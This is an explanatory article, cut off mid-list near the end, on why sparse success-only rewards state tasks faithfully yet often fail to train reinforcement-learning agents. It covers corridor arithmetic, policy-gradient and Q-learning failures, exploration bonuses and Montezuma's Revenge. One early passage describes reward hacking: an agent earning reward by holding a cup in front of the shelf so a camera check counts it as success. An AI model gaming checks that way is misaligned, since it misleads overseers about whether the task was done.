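# Sparse success-only rewards that state the task correctly but fail to train agents

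## What a faithful reward is, and two ways to judge one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a number called reward, without being shown the right moves. When the agent acts, a rule called the reward function gives it some reward, and an algorithm then makes the behaviour that led to more reward more likely.

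The simplest reward function gives 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise. This is called a success-only, binary or outcome reward. It is the main kind of sparse reward, which is any reward that takes the same value on almost every step. Designers like success-only rewards because they are hard to get wrong, since they reward only what the designer wants. But an agent that never happens to succeed receives only zeros, so the algorithm has no basis for changing it in one direction rather than another. The agent then learns nothing, even though the reward describes the task exactly. Whether that makes it a bad reward depends on what one thinks a reward is for, and researchers have held two views about that.

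### A cup and a shelf

A robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. Twenty times a second, its program reads the state, which is everything relevant about the situation at that moment: the joint angles, the cup's position, and whether the gripper is holding the cup. The program then sends the motors a command, called the action. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning changes this rule. A rollout is one complete attempt. If the robot gets ten seconds, a rollout has at most 200 steps. The cup's starting position varies slightly and the gripper sometimes slips, so the same policy will succeed on some rollouts and fail on others.

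The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally. At γ = 0 only the immediate one counts. The algorithm tries to maximise the expected return, the average over all the rollouts that a policy might produce.

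The task metric is the measure of performance the designer has in mind, here the share of attempts that end with the cup on the shelf. It can differ from the expected return, and much of what follows depends on when the two agree.

### Why the success-only reward ranks every policy correctly

Let p be the probability that a given policy gets the cup onto the shelf in time. The robot receives 1 at the moment of success, when the rollout ends, and 0 at every other step. With γ = 1, the return of any single rollout is either 1 or 0, so

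expected return = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The expected return is the probability of success. A policy that succeeds seven times in ten has an expected return of 0.7, one that succeeds half the time has 0.5, and the same holds for every policy anyone could write down. (It matters that success ends the rollout. If the robot could take the cup down and put it back for another point, the return would count placements, and a robot that kept shuffling the cup would outrank one that placed it and stopped.)

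A reward is faithful if it ranks all policies in the same order as the task metric. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) use the same test in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* when they ask which goals a reward can express. The reward must rank one policy above another exactly when the goal does. Fidelity error is any departure from the task metric's ranking, and the cup reward has none.

The ranking is also correct for policies that always fail. A policy that carries the cup to within a centimetre of the shelf and always drops it has p = 0, and so does a policy that never moves the arm. The reward ties them because neither puts a cup on a shelf. A learner would benefit from knowing that the first policy is much closer to working, but the task metric doesn't measure this, so a reward that matches the metric can't either.

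Several ordinary design choices break the equality, most commonly discounting. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Over longer rollouts, discounting can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a careful policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 180 steps, while a hasty one succeeds 60 per cent of the time and takes 40. Their discounted returns are about 0.15 and 0.40, so the hasty policy ranks higher even though it drops far more cups. Bowling and colleagues treat the discount as part of what the goal determines. On that view, the reward is still faithful if the designer would accept the extra dropped cups to save that much time. In practice, though, the discount often comes from the algorithm rather than the goal. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, notes that designers frequently train agents on discounted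 returns and then score them without discounting.

Discounting makes a success-only reward less faithful, but it is useful because it can provide the reward's only hint about direction. Murphy gives the example of a strip of squares with a reward of 1 for entering the square at one end. With γ = 0.9, a step towards the goal from the middle of the strip is worth 0.9 and a step away is worth about 0.73. With γ = 1, which makes the reward exactly faithful, both steps have the same value because an agent that steps away can still turn round and reach the goal.

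A time limit can cause a similar problem. The p in the calculation is the probability of success within ten seconds, so a policy that always places the cup but takes twelve seconds scores 0. A policy that places it within the limit three times in ten scores 0.3. If the designer only wants the cup on the shelf eventually, the reward ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

Then there is the success check itself. Suppose a camera decides whether the cup is on the shelf, and that it misses a fraction m of the real successes and reports success in a fraction f of the failures. The expected return becomes the probability that the camera reports success:

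p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − m − f)p.

If m and f are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, this still rises with p, so the rewards are inaccurate but still rank the policies correctly. The ranking fails when the errors depend on the policy. If the camera mistakes a cup held in front of the shelf for a cup standing on it, a policy that holds the cup there earns close to 1 with p = 0, and the algorithm will strengthen that policy as readily as one that really succeeds. Earning high reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Good checks can be hard to build. Murphy mentions agents in the video game Minecraft that are given instructions such as shearing a sheep for wool, where a single moment of play may not show whether the agent has done it. MineDojo trained a separate model on captioned video to judge the last several frames.

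### Judging the reward and judging what it trains

One view is that a reward should state the task and nothing else. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto gave the best-known version of this advice, which is to use the reward to say what you want, not how to get it. Sorg explains that a designer rarely knows the best behaviour well enough to program it directly, so it is often more robust to build in the goal and let the agent work out the behaviour. Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal fits this view, since it is a preference over histories and makes no reference to the environment in which the agent will pursue it. By this standard the cup reward is perfect, and one can establish that without training anything.

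Barto also contributed to the other view, which starts from the fact that one reward function normally does two jobs. As Sorg explains, it both scores the agent and steers its learning, and the best function for one job may not be the best for the other. Sorg's example is a chess program whose designer wants it to win as often as possible. A reward for winning matches that goal exactly, but it arrives so rarely that it can be hard for a learning algorithm to use. It might help to reward the program for taking the opponent's queen as well, even though the designer cares only about winning.

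Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the idea into a formal problem. In the notation that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, and Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *STRIDE*, later adapted from it, the problem is to choose the reward function R that maximises

F(A(R)).

Here A is the learner, meaning the whole training arrangement: the algorithm, its settings, the initial policy and the number of rollouts available. Given a reward R, the learner produces a policy, A(R), which the task metric F scores. The best R is the one whose trained policy scores highest. In the 2009 version, F scores the agent's entire history of learning, averaged over a range of environments, so a reward scores higher if it makes the agent competent early. The later papers score only the final policy.

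The formula does not require the best R to agree with F. If a learner always found the best policy for whatever reward it received, no reward could beat a faithful one, because the best policy for a faithful reward is also the best policy for F. Sorg makes the general point that an agent without limits gains nothing from a redesigned reward. Real learners, however, have limits. Suppose 10,000 rollouts with the success-only reward leave the cup robot where it began, with p = 0, while 10,000 rollouts with a reward for bringing the cup closer to the shelf produce a policy with p = 0.8. The second reward is dense, meaning it varies on most steps. It is also a proxy, a stand-in that can disagree with the task metric, since it gives some reward for a cup that only ever hovers near the shelf. Despite these fidelity errors, it is the better reward for this learner because it raises the success rate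 from 0 to 0.8.

Singh and colleagues showed that this can happen in small simulations. They put an agent in a six-by-six grid with two boxes. A closed box held food, but the food escapes once the box was fully open, so the agent had to eat during the single step when the box was half open. Each meal added one to F. In one version, food appeared only after step 10,000 of a 20,000-step life, so no behaviour could increase F before then. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for ordinary hunger and only −0.01 for being hungry beside a half-open box, which was enough to make agents practise opening boxes before food appeared. Once it did, they immediately ate at a nearly constant rate, whereas agents with the best reward based on eating alone first had to discover that boxes contained food. In a companion experiment, the best reward penalised thirst, though drinking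 added nothing to F.

Sorg found a case in which the best reward contradicts the designer's preferences. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1, and the agent can catch a fish only by carrying a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning to do that takes about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward in the search strongly rewarded worms and penalized fish, because the agent could learn to fish in that time but would have too few steps left to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps, the best reward penalized worms and rewarded fish. When the designer's values were used as the reward, even after tuning to encourage or discourage early exploration, agents did not benefit from fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

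In both of these toy worlds, the researchers found the winning reward by training agents on every candidate. One can check whether a reward is faithful by reasoning about it, but applying the second standard usually requires training, because F(A(R)) is usually unknown until someone has run A. Ma and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots and went through up to 400 candidates per task.

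How well a reward trains an agent also depends on the learner as much as on the reward. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward may perform very differently with another algorithm, or with the same algorithm under other settings. In their own comparison, they trained directly on the task metric, which for their two-handed manipulation tasks is a success-only reward, but they used settings tuned to make human-written dense rewards work well. A poor result for the success-only reward under those settings therefore doesn't show that it would also do poorly with a different algorithm or different settings.

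Some designers try to combine the two standards. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists invariance and informativeness as separate goals. Any policy that is best under an invariant reward is also best under the original reward, and an informative reward speeds up learning. Invariance is weaker than full faithfulness because it protects only the top of the ranking. Potential-based shaping, a well-known method, achieves invariance by giving extra reward only for changes in a score attached to states. Informativeness depends on the learner, and some of Devidze's rewards change during training to suit the learner's current policy.

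### Two ways for a correct reward to fail

Murphy writes that "even if the reward function is correct, optimizing it is not always easy," and gives sparse rewards as the main example. The difficulty has two sources, which need different remedies.

Exploration is the problem of finding behaviour that earns any reward. A common method has the agent usually take the action that currently looks best but, with some small probability, take a random one. This is very unlikely to work for the cup task, because the arm has to reach, grip, lift, carry and release in that order, and random movements twenty times a second mostly cancel out. Murphy calls the resulting behaviour dithering. Until one rollout succeeds, every return is 0, so the learner has no way to rank the policies it has tried.

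Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions produced a later reward. Suppose the robot does succeed once, at step 140, and receives a single reward of 1. The learner has to divide the credit among 140 actions, including a well-timed grip at step 60 and a pointless wobble at step 100. If it credits them all equally, it strengthens the wobble along with the grip, and it will need many more rollouts, some with the wobble and some without, to tell which one helped.

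Learning algorithms can pass a late reward back to earlier states. Monte Carlo estimation plays each rollout to the end and credits every state along the way with the reward that followed. These estimates are very noisy because so much happens between a state and the end of the rollout. Temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate of how much reward to expect from each state and moves it towards the estimate for the next state, so value spreads backwards from the goal. Singh and colleagues compare such learned values to secondary rewards in animals, where a signal that predicts food becomes rewarding itself. A learner with good value estimates has in effect built its own dense reward out of a sparse one. But it can't do this until it first succeeds, so a failure of exploration hides any problem with credit assignment.

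The initial success rate, the share of rollouts that succeed before any training, roughly indicates which obstacle a learner faces. If it is zero or close to it, the learner must first find a success. If it is a few per cent and the rollouts are long, the learner already has some successes and must work out which actions were useful. Giving the cup robot a few recorded successes would solve the first problem, but it would still have to work out which of the 140 actions in each recording put the cup on the shelf.

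## A corridor with one reward at the end: the arithmetic of failure

In a corridor of N steps, the agent has four actions at every step, and only one is correct. The correct action moves it one step forward, and any other action ends the attempt. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the last step and 0 for everything else. As with the cup, this reward is faithful if there is no discounting, because the expected return is the success rate p. The corridor is simple enough to calculate how long a learner will take to learn anything from the reward.

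### One attempt in a trillion

An agent that picks actions at random gets all N right with probability 1/4^N, so it needs 4^N attempts on average to succeed once.

| Steps | Average attempts to the first success | Time at a million attempts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 1 second |
| 15 | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
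| 30 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 36,500 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would manage only five more steps in the same time.

Partial knowledge hardly shows in the score. Suppose an agent already knows the first ten actions of a 20-step corridor and guesses the rest. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, a million times as often as the random agent. But if each makes a thousand attempts, both will almost certainly score 0.

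Researchers often use corridors like this to study exploration. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a version with two actions per step and argues that this simple task represents the exploration problem in sparse-reward tasks well. However, the correct action has to vary unpredictably from step to step. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) points out that if the correct action is always "right", for example, a neural network can generalise from one step to the next and suddenly solve the whole chain. In the corridor here, the correct action for each step is fixed at random before training starts, and the agent can see which step it has reached.

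If every correct step earns a reward of 1, an agent that repeats whatever has earned reward before, and otherwise guesses, needs four guesses on average to find the right action at each step, or 80 for all 20 steps. A correct guess takes it to the next step within the same attempt, so only the 60 wrong guesses end an attempt. The agent gets through the corridor after about 61 attempts on average, while the random agent needs 1.1 trillion.

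### Why the gradient shrinks with the success rate

Policy-gradient methods are a common way to train an agent. The policy has adjustable numbers called parameters. The gradient of the success rate p gives, for each parameter, how fast p would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The algorithm moves the parameters a small step along the gradient, runs the new policy, and repeats.

To see what a success-only reward does to this gradient, let P(τ) be the probability that the current policy produces a particular rollout τ. The success rate is the sum of P(τ) over all successful rollouts. The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so

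∇p = Σ ∇P(τ) = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ),

where both sums run over successful rollouts only. Given that a rollout has succeeded, the probability that it was τ is P(τ)/p. Taking out a factor of p therefore turns the sum into an average:

∇p = p × (average of ∇log P(τ) over successful rollouts).

The score, ∇log P(τ), points in the direction of parameter change that most increases the probability of rollout τ. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proves the same identity in another form, that the average score over successful rollouts is the gradient of log p.

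The average score points in a useful direction, but the factor p can make the gradient tiny. If every score has length at most G, the gradient has length at most pG. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) derives a similar bound for discounted rewards.

Suppose the corridor policy has one parameter for each action at each step, with a higher parameter meaning a higher probability (a softmax policy). Only one sequence of actions succeeds. Under the random policy, the gradient of that sequence's log-probability, called its score, is +3/4 for each correct action and −1/4 for each wrong one. For 20 steps this vector has length 3.9 and favours the correct action at every step. Multiplying it by p, the probability of success, leaves a gradient of length 3.5 × 10⁻¹². Even if the agent had the exact gradient at every update and used a step size of 1, raising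 the chance of a correct choice at each step from a quarter to a half would take about 76 billion updates. The agent would then get through the corridor about once in a million attempts.

In practice, the agent estimates the gradient by running M rollouts, adding up the scores of those that succeeded, and dividing by M. If none succeeded, the estimate is exactly zero. For the 20-step corridor, the chance that a batch of a million rollouts gives a nonzero estimate is less than one in a million. Many algorithms subtract the batch's average reward to reduce noise, but this doesn't help when every rollout fails, because the average is also 0. A language model that fails every attempt in a group gets no gradient for the same reason. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, observe that zero is quite an accurate estimate of the gradient's size,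 since the true gradient is nearly zero, but it contains no information about direction, which the learner needs.

An obvious response is to divide by p. On a single task, log p ranks policies exactly as p does, and its gradient lacks the shrinking factor. In the 20-step corridor it has length 3.9 instead of 3.5 × 10⁻¹². Tajwar and colleagues' method, MaxRL, estimates this gradient by dividing the summed scores by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts. It did better than standard methods in all their tests. But with no successes there is nothing to average, and MaxRL makes no update either. For the practical version of the method, *SERA* (2026) gives the expected update as

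[1 − (1 − p)^(M−1)] × ∇log p.

With M = 64 rollouts and a success rate of 5 per cent, the bracket is 0.96 and the correction works almost perfectly. For a random agent in the 20-step corridor, the bracket is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. So dividing by p makes better use of rare successes once they occur, but does little to bring the first one sooner.

### Exponentially long waits and exponentially flat landscapes

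Two formal results generalise the argument, each addressing a different obstacle. Kakade and Langford's concerns the time needed to find the reward. Their agent moves along a line of n states towards a goal at the right-hand end. In each state, two actions take it left and one takes it right, and errors do not end the attempt. An agent that chooses uniformly at random needs 3(2^n − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 states. Any method that learns only from its current policy's behaviour needs at least that many steps before it can improve. Using importance sampling to learn from another policy that does reach the goal would not solve the problem. Importance sampling reweights the other policy's rollouts by how likely the current policy was to produce them, and the weights would have to be exponentially large.

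The other result holds even when the learner knows the gradient exactly. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) consider a deterministic chain of H + 2 states with four actions, a single rewarding action at the far end, and a discount factor of H/(H + 1). The policy's parameters are the action probabilities. No probability is exactly 0 or 1, and the action that leads to the reward has a probability below 1/4 in every state. The length of the gradient is then at most (1/3)^(H/4), although the policy's return is roughly H/8 or more below the best possible. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions don't help.

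The theorem covers derivatives up to order H/(40 log 2H) − 1, which includes the ordinary gradient only once H reaches about 560, where the bound is around 10⁻⁶⁷. For the ordinary gradient, it therefore applies only to very long chains, though the corridor calculation shows the same effect at 20 steps. Agarwal and colleagues also stress that the theorem applies to methods that search for a policy with a small gradient. Such a method would stop at the starting policy. The theorem doesn't imply that the chain is hard for every learner.

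Gradient ascent may still reach the best policy eventually. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it does for softmax policies when the gradient is exact and attempts can begin in any state, but they don't bound how long it takes. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs an environment in which it takes exponential time.

### Q-learning that starts at zero

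Q-learning works differently but gets stuck in the same place. It is a form of temporal-difference learning with a separate estimate, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest Q-value in the next state).

If every estimate starts at 0 and every reward so far has been 0, the target is also 0, so the update changes nothing. All four actions keep the same estimate, so an agent that breaks ties at random acts randomly until its first success.

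Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this search can take time exponential in the depth of the state space. The proof treats the agent's distance from the goal as a random walk. It assumes that actions have predictable effects, that the agent can undo every action, and that each state (apart from those at the outer edge) offers the same mix of actions leading towards the goal and away from it. The expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest distance from the goal if a random action that changes the agent's distance is more likely to increase it than reduce it, but only linearly if the two are equally likely. In Whitehead's plots, the search time climbs quickly even with a 51 per cent chance of moving away. Whitehead thought many interesting tasks would be like this, since someone who fits engine parts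 together at random will more often do something useless or harmful than something helpful.

In the simplest form of Q-learning, the corridor agent's first success raises its value estimate only for the correct action at step 20. To raise the estimate for step 19, the agent has to reach step 20 again, still by luck, which takes 4¹⁹ attempts on average. Step 18 then takes 4¹⁸, and so on back to the start. The total is about 1.47 trillion attempts, and the first success accounts for three quarters of it. The agent could save the last quarter by storing the successful attempt and replaying it to pass the value back along the whole corridor, but this wouldn't make the first success come any sooner.

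### How many bits an attempt provides

Information theory gives another measure of the problem. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, the most that a yes-or-no outcome can carry. At a success rate of one in a million it is about 0.00002 bits, because the observer could have predicted the failure almost every time. For a random agent in the 20-step corridor it is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits.

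Specifying one action out of four takes 2 bits, so the full solution takes 40. At 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits per attempt, collecting 40 bits takes about a trillion attempts, in line with the direct calculation. Nearly all of that information arrives in a single success, which provides 40 bits because it identifies all 20 correct actions. An agent that recorded those actions could repeat them for ever, but a policy-gradient learner makes only a small adjustment towards them.

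Besides the reward, the agent can observe how far it got. If an attempt ends at step 4, the first three actions were right and the fourth was wrong. For a random policy, the step at which an attempt ends carries about 1.08 bits of information, roughly 30 billion times as much as the reward. Neither the policy gradient nor Q-learning with its values initialized to zero uses this information, because in both, only reward can make one action look better than another.

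### Learners for which the same reward is enough

A planner that knows the corridor's rules can find the route without first reaching the goal by chance. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts every state at a value of 0 and updates all the values in repeated sweeps. Each update sets a state's value to the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any action offers. After one sweep, only step 20 has a positive value. After two, step 19 does too, and after 20, the positive values reach the start. An agent that always moves to the most valuable next state then walks straight to the end. Each sweep checks four actions at each of 20 steps, so the 20 sweeps take 1,600 checks.

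In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) prove that in any environment where actions have fixed effects and only the goal gives a reward, the number of sweeps needed equals the number of steps on the shortest path to the goal, and the resulting policy follows that path. They also show that if the agent must pass a series of checkpoints in order and can collect each reward only once, the number of sweeps falls to the number of steps in the longest gap between rewards. Rewarding every fifth step of the corridor would reduce 20 sweeps to five, a modest reduction compared with that for a random agent. If the agent can collect a checkpoint reward repeatedly, it may never reach the goal. In one of their examples, a revisitable state gives a reward of 100 and the goal gives 10, and the planned policy stays at the revisitable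 state forever.

Learners that don't know the rules can also learn from the success-only reward, provided they seek out actions they have not tried. Suppose the same Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates at 1 instead of 0, always chooses an action with the highest estimate, replaces the old estimate completely at each update, and applies no discount. A wrong action ends the attempt with no reward, so its estimate drops to 0 and the agent never chooses it again. A correct action leads to a state where some action still has an estimate of 1, so its own estimate stays at 1. Each failed attempt therefore eliminates one of the corridor's 60 wrong actions, and the agent must succeed by its 61st attempt. It does about as well as the agent that received a reward for every correct step.

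The corridor, the reward and the update formula are the same as for the agent that needed a trillion attempts. The decisive difference is the starting estimates, so the failure comes from the combination of reward and learner.

*The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proves that either higher initial values or a penalty for each action can make an exponential search manageable. Their *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993) analyses the penalty. Q-learning starts with all its value estimates at zero, and the agent receives −1 for every action until it reaches the goal. This reward is the same everywhere, so it gives no hint of where the goal is, but it lowers the estimate of every action the agent tries and makes untried ones look better. In an environment with n states, where each action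 always has the same effect and every state can be reached from every other, the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal grows at most as n³. No learner that starts without knowledge of the environment has a better worst-case rate. The penalty would be a poor choice for the corridor, however, because an agent that fails immediately would receive a total of −1, while one that gets through would receive −20.

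Later work extended these guarantees to environments where chance affects what an action does. In *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a history of such results, Langford credits Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh with the first one in 1998 and says Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz got the same result by having the agent maximise observed reward plus an allowance for uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues cite the two algorithms, E³ and R-MAX, as methods that solve their own chain with a polynomial amount of experience.

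Changing the gradient can also help. Each entry of the ordinary softmax gradient is multiplied by the probability of reaching its state. For step 20 of the corridor, this is 4⁻¹⁹, however much a correct choice there would help. The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient to remove this factor, and Agarwal and colleagues' limit on the number of updates it needs doesn't depend on how rarely the policy visits important states. *MADE* (2021) converged quickly on Agarwal and colleagues' chain by adding a term that favours rarely visited states. Both results assume exact gradients. An agent that learns from its own rollouts would still have to reach step 20 to find out what its actions there are worth.

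Kakade and Langford propose starting some attempts further along. If attempts in the 20-step corridor begin at a random step, even a random agent succeeds about once in 60 tries, mostly from the last step or two. It can then learn backwards from the goal, as one successful system for the video game Montezuma's Revenge did. This works only if someone can place the agent in the middle of the task, which is easy in most simulators but often hard with a physical robot.

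In small environments, ordinary learners may just need more training. Zhai and colleagues trained Q-learning on a small version of Pac-Man with rewards only for winning and losing. It won 0.6 per cent of games after 1,000 training games, 89.5 per cent after 1,500 and 96.0 per cent after 2,500. Adding a reward of 10 for each food pellet raised the win rate after 1,000 games to 93.6 per cent, but by 2,500 games the difference had shrunk to about two points. With rewards of 1 for each pellet and 1 for each move survived, the agent won only 12.9 per cent of games after 2,500 training games, because it concentrated on dodging the ghost.

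The guarantees for exploring learners become less useful as environments grow, because the experience they require grows with the number of states. An arm with seven joints, each measured to one part in a hundred, has 10¹⁴ possible positions, not counting the position of the cup. No agent could try every action in each of them, so agents have to generalise from the states they have seen.

Many tasks are more forgiving than the corridor. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) finds that many environments can be solved by estimating how well a random agent would do after each possible action and picking the best, perhaps while looking a few steps ahead. The number of samples needed grows exponentially only with the length of that short lookahead, which helps to explain why random exploration often works in practice. The method wouldn't work in the 20-step corridor, where an agent that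 takes the correct first action and then acts randomly succeeds only once in 275 billion attempts.

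## Montezuma's Revenge: a game score that random play almost never earns

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s game for the Atari 2600 console in which a small explorer climbs around an underground temple collecting keys and treasure. Its makers never meant it as a test of learning algorithms, but its first room poses much the same problem as the corridor. To reach the first key, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb up a third ladder. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) writes the chance that a random agent gets there as a product:

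p(key) = p(down ladder 1) × p(down rope) × p(down ladder 2) × p(over skull) × p(up ladder 3).

If random play completed each of the five moves one time in twenty, it would reach the key about once in 3.2 million tries. Each move also takes many joystick actions. Agents usually choose one of 18 actions about 15 times a second. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) estimate that a player needs precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards.

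The game's score is sparse, but it is not strictly a success-only reward. An agent earns points for picking up a key, using it and collecting treasure, so it can score well without finishing a level. There is also no single moment when the task is done, because each completed level leads to another. Researchers generally use the score to measure performance on the task too, so the reward matches the task by definition, apart from discounting.

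Early deep Q-networks, which combine Q-learning with a neural network and explore by occasionally acting at random, scored at or near zero. Ecoffet and colleagues found that later agents without a special exploration method, some trained on up to 22 billion frames (more than eleven years of play), scored 2,500 or less and never finished the first level. Knowing the rules, which helped in the corridor, didn't help here. UCT, a tree-search planner that could try out moves in the game's emulator, scored 0 because the game has too many states to search.

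Pitfall, another Atari game, is harder still. It has 32 positive rewards scattered over 255 rooms, and the player loses a few points for many actions. An agent that explores therefore loses points long before it gains any, and the usual algorithms learn to stand still or move around near the start. The reward in the corridor gave the agent no direction, whereas the early rewards in Pitfall steer it away from exploring.

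### Bonuses for unfamiliar screens

From 2016, the main response was to leave the score alone and add a second reward for novelty. The agent trains on

r = game reward + β × bonus,

where the bonus is large in unfamiliar states and β sets its weight. Researchers still judge the agent on the score alone.

The simplest bonus would count how often the agent has visited each state, but exact screen images rarely repeat, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. Pseudo-counts get round this with a model that estimates how probable each image is, given the images so far. Let ρ be the model's probability for an image, and ρ′ its probability after training on that image once more. If the image had appeared N times among n, the two would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

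N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ),

and the bonus is 1/√N. An image that the model treats as seen four times is worth 0.5, and one it treats as seen a hundred times is worth 0.1. This method reached 6,600 points in 2016, according to Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*.

Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty without estimating probabilities. It uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first one's output on the screens the agent visits. The prediction error is small on familiar screens and large on new ones, so it can serve as the bonus. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) quote RND's score as 8,152 in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. That is only modestly above the pseudo-count result, although RND used 1.97 billion frames and the earlier method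 used 100 million.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two reasons why agents trained with exploration bonuses stop making progress. The first, which they call detachment, happens when the agent has used up the bonus on the way to an area it hasn't finished exploring. Suppose it explores half of one wing of the temple, then drifts by chance into another wing and explores all of it. No bonus remains on the route back to the unfinished wing, and its network has probably forgotten the route, so nothing leads it back to where the new rooms begin. The second is derailment. To explore beyond a distant room, the agent must first return to it, but the random actions it uses to explore can throw it off course on the way. It arrives less often when the route is longer and requires more exact moves.

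It was also unclear whether the bonuses worked outside this one game. Published results used different algorithms and amounts of training, so Ali Taïga and colleagues put several bonuses into the same agent, a strong deep Q-learner called Rainbow, and trained each version for 200 million frames. On Montezuma's Revenge the bonuses clearly helped. RND did no better than two versions of the older pseudo-count method, with all three averaging close to 5,000 points, while exploring with occasional random actions did poorly.

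The benefit disappeared on six other Atari games that researchers had classed as hard to explore: Gravitar, Private Eye, Venture, Solaris, Pitfall and Freeway. Taking occasional random actions worked as well as every bonus on these games, and clearly better on Gravitar. Across 60 games, the bonuses improved some scores and lowered others by about as much. Ali Taïga and colleagues then retuned two of the bonuses on five easier games, in case tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had been the problem. They also extended training on the hard games to a billion frames. Neither change altered the conclusion. They suggest that much of the apparent progress on Montezuma's Revenge may have come from better network architectures.

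Their experiment also shows how much a game's difficulty depends on the learner. Researchers had classed those six games as hard because an early deep Q-network that explored by taking occasional random actions did badly on them. Ali Taïga and colleagues say this no longer holds for stronger agents, even with the same rewards and the same crude exploration. Where an agent doesn't need a bonus, adding one has a drawback, because it gives the agent something to pursue besides the score.

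### Starting one jump from the key

OpenAI changed where each attempt began, but kept the same reward and exploration method. Kakade and Langford had proposed starting some attempts further along, and OpenAI chose its starting points from a recording of one human game.

At first the agent starts every attempt near the end of the recording. In the first room, that would mean standing in front of the key, where a single jump earns the reward. Once at least 20 per cent of attempts match or beat the human's score from that point on, the starting point moves back a little. The agent next has to climb the last part of the ladder, then jump the skull and climb, and so on until it plays from the beginning without the recording. At each stage it only has to discover a short stretch of new behaviour, because it has already learned what comes after. OpenAI says this lets the agent learn a sequence of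 N actions in time proportional to N instead of exponential in N.

The trained agent scored 74,500, more than any earlier published result. It learned from the game score rather than by copying the human's actions, so it could find better ones. Choosing where to start solved almost all of the exploration problem, but learning was still difficult. The agent could rarely reproduce the exact states in the recording, so it had to cope with similar ones. The randomness of its actions also needed careful tuning, because with too much it made too many mistakes to get through the whole game, and with too little it stopped trying alternatives. Some runs failed to converge, and OpenAI found no settings that could train the whole sequence on Gravitar or Pitfall.

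The policy was also brittle. Its average score fell to about 10,000 with sticky actions, a test in which the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at every frame. Replacing 1 per cent of its actions with random ones, each held for four frames, reduced the score to 8,400. OpenAI says human players also lose points under such disturbances, though fewer. RND's score of 8,152 was measured with sticky actions, so the fair comparison is with the policy's average of about 10,000, not the 74,500 it scored in an undisturbed game.

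Ecoffet and colleagues' Go-Explore removed the need for a human recording. The program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, treating two screens as the same if they match after shrinking to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey. It repeatedly picks an archived situation, loads a saved state of the game to return there, and then acts at random. Loading the state prevents derailment, where random actions stop the program from getting back to a situation, and the archive prevents detachment, where it loses track of promising situations. A second stage then trains a policy on the best routes. The method averaged about 43,800 points. When the archive also distinguished situations by the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys held, the average rose to 666,474, and the best run completed 1,441 levels.

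### Go-With-Uncertainty

Mhammedi and Cohan's method, Go-With-Uncertainty, also separates finding a good route from learning to follow it. No policy learns anything during the search. Many copies of the game, called particles, run at once with random actions, and the program keeps moving the failures to wherever the best survivor has got to. For Montezuma's Revenge it works like this:

1. The program starts 128 particles in the opening state, in four groups of 32.
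2. Each particle picks one action at random and holds it for 5 to 15 steps, though at every step there is a 20 per cent chance of a random action instead. It stops early if it earns points or loses a life. Losing a life counts as death.
3. The program saves a snapshot of each survivor and records which earlier snapshot it came from.
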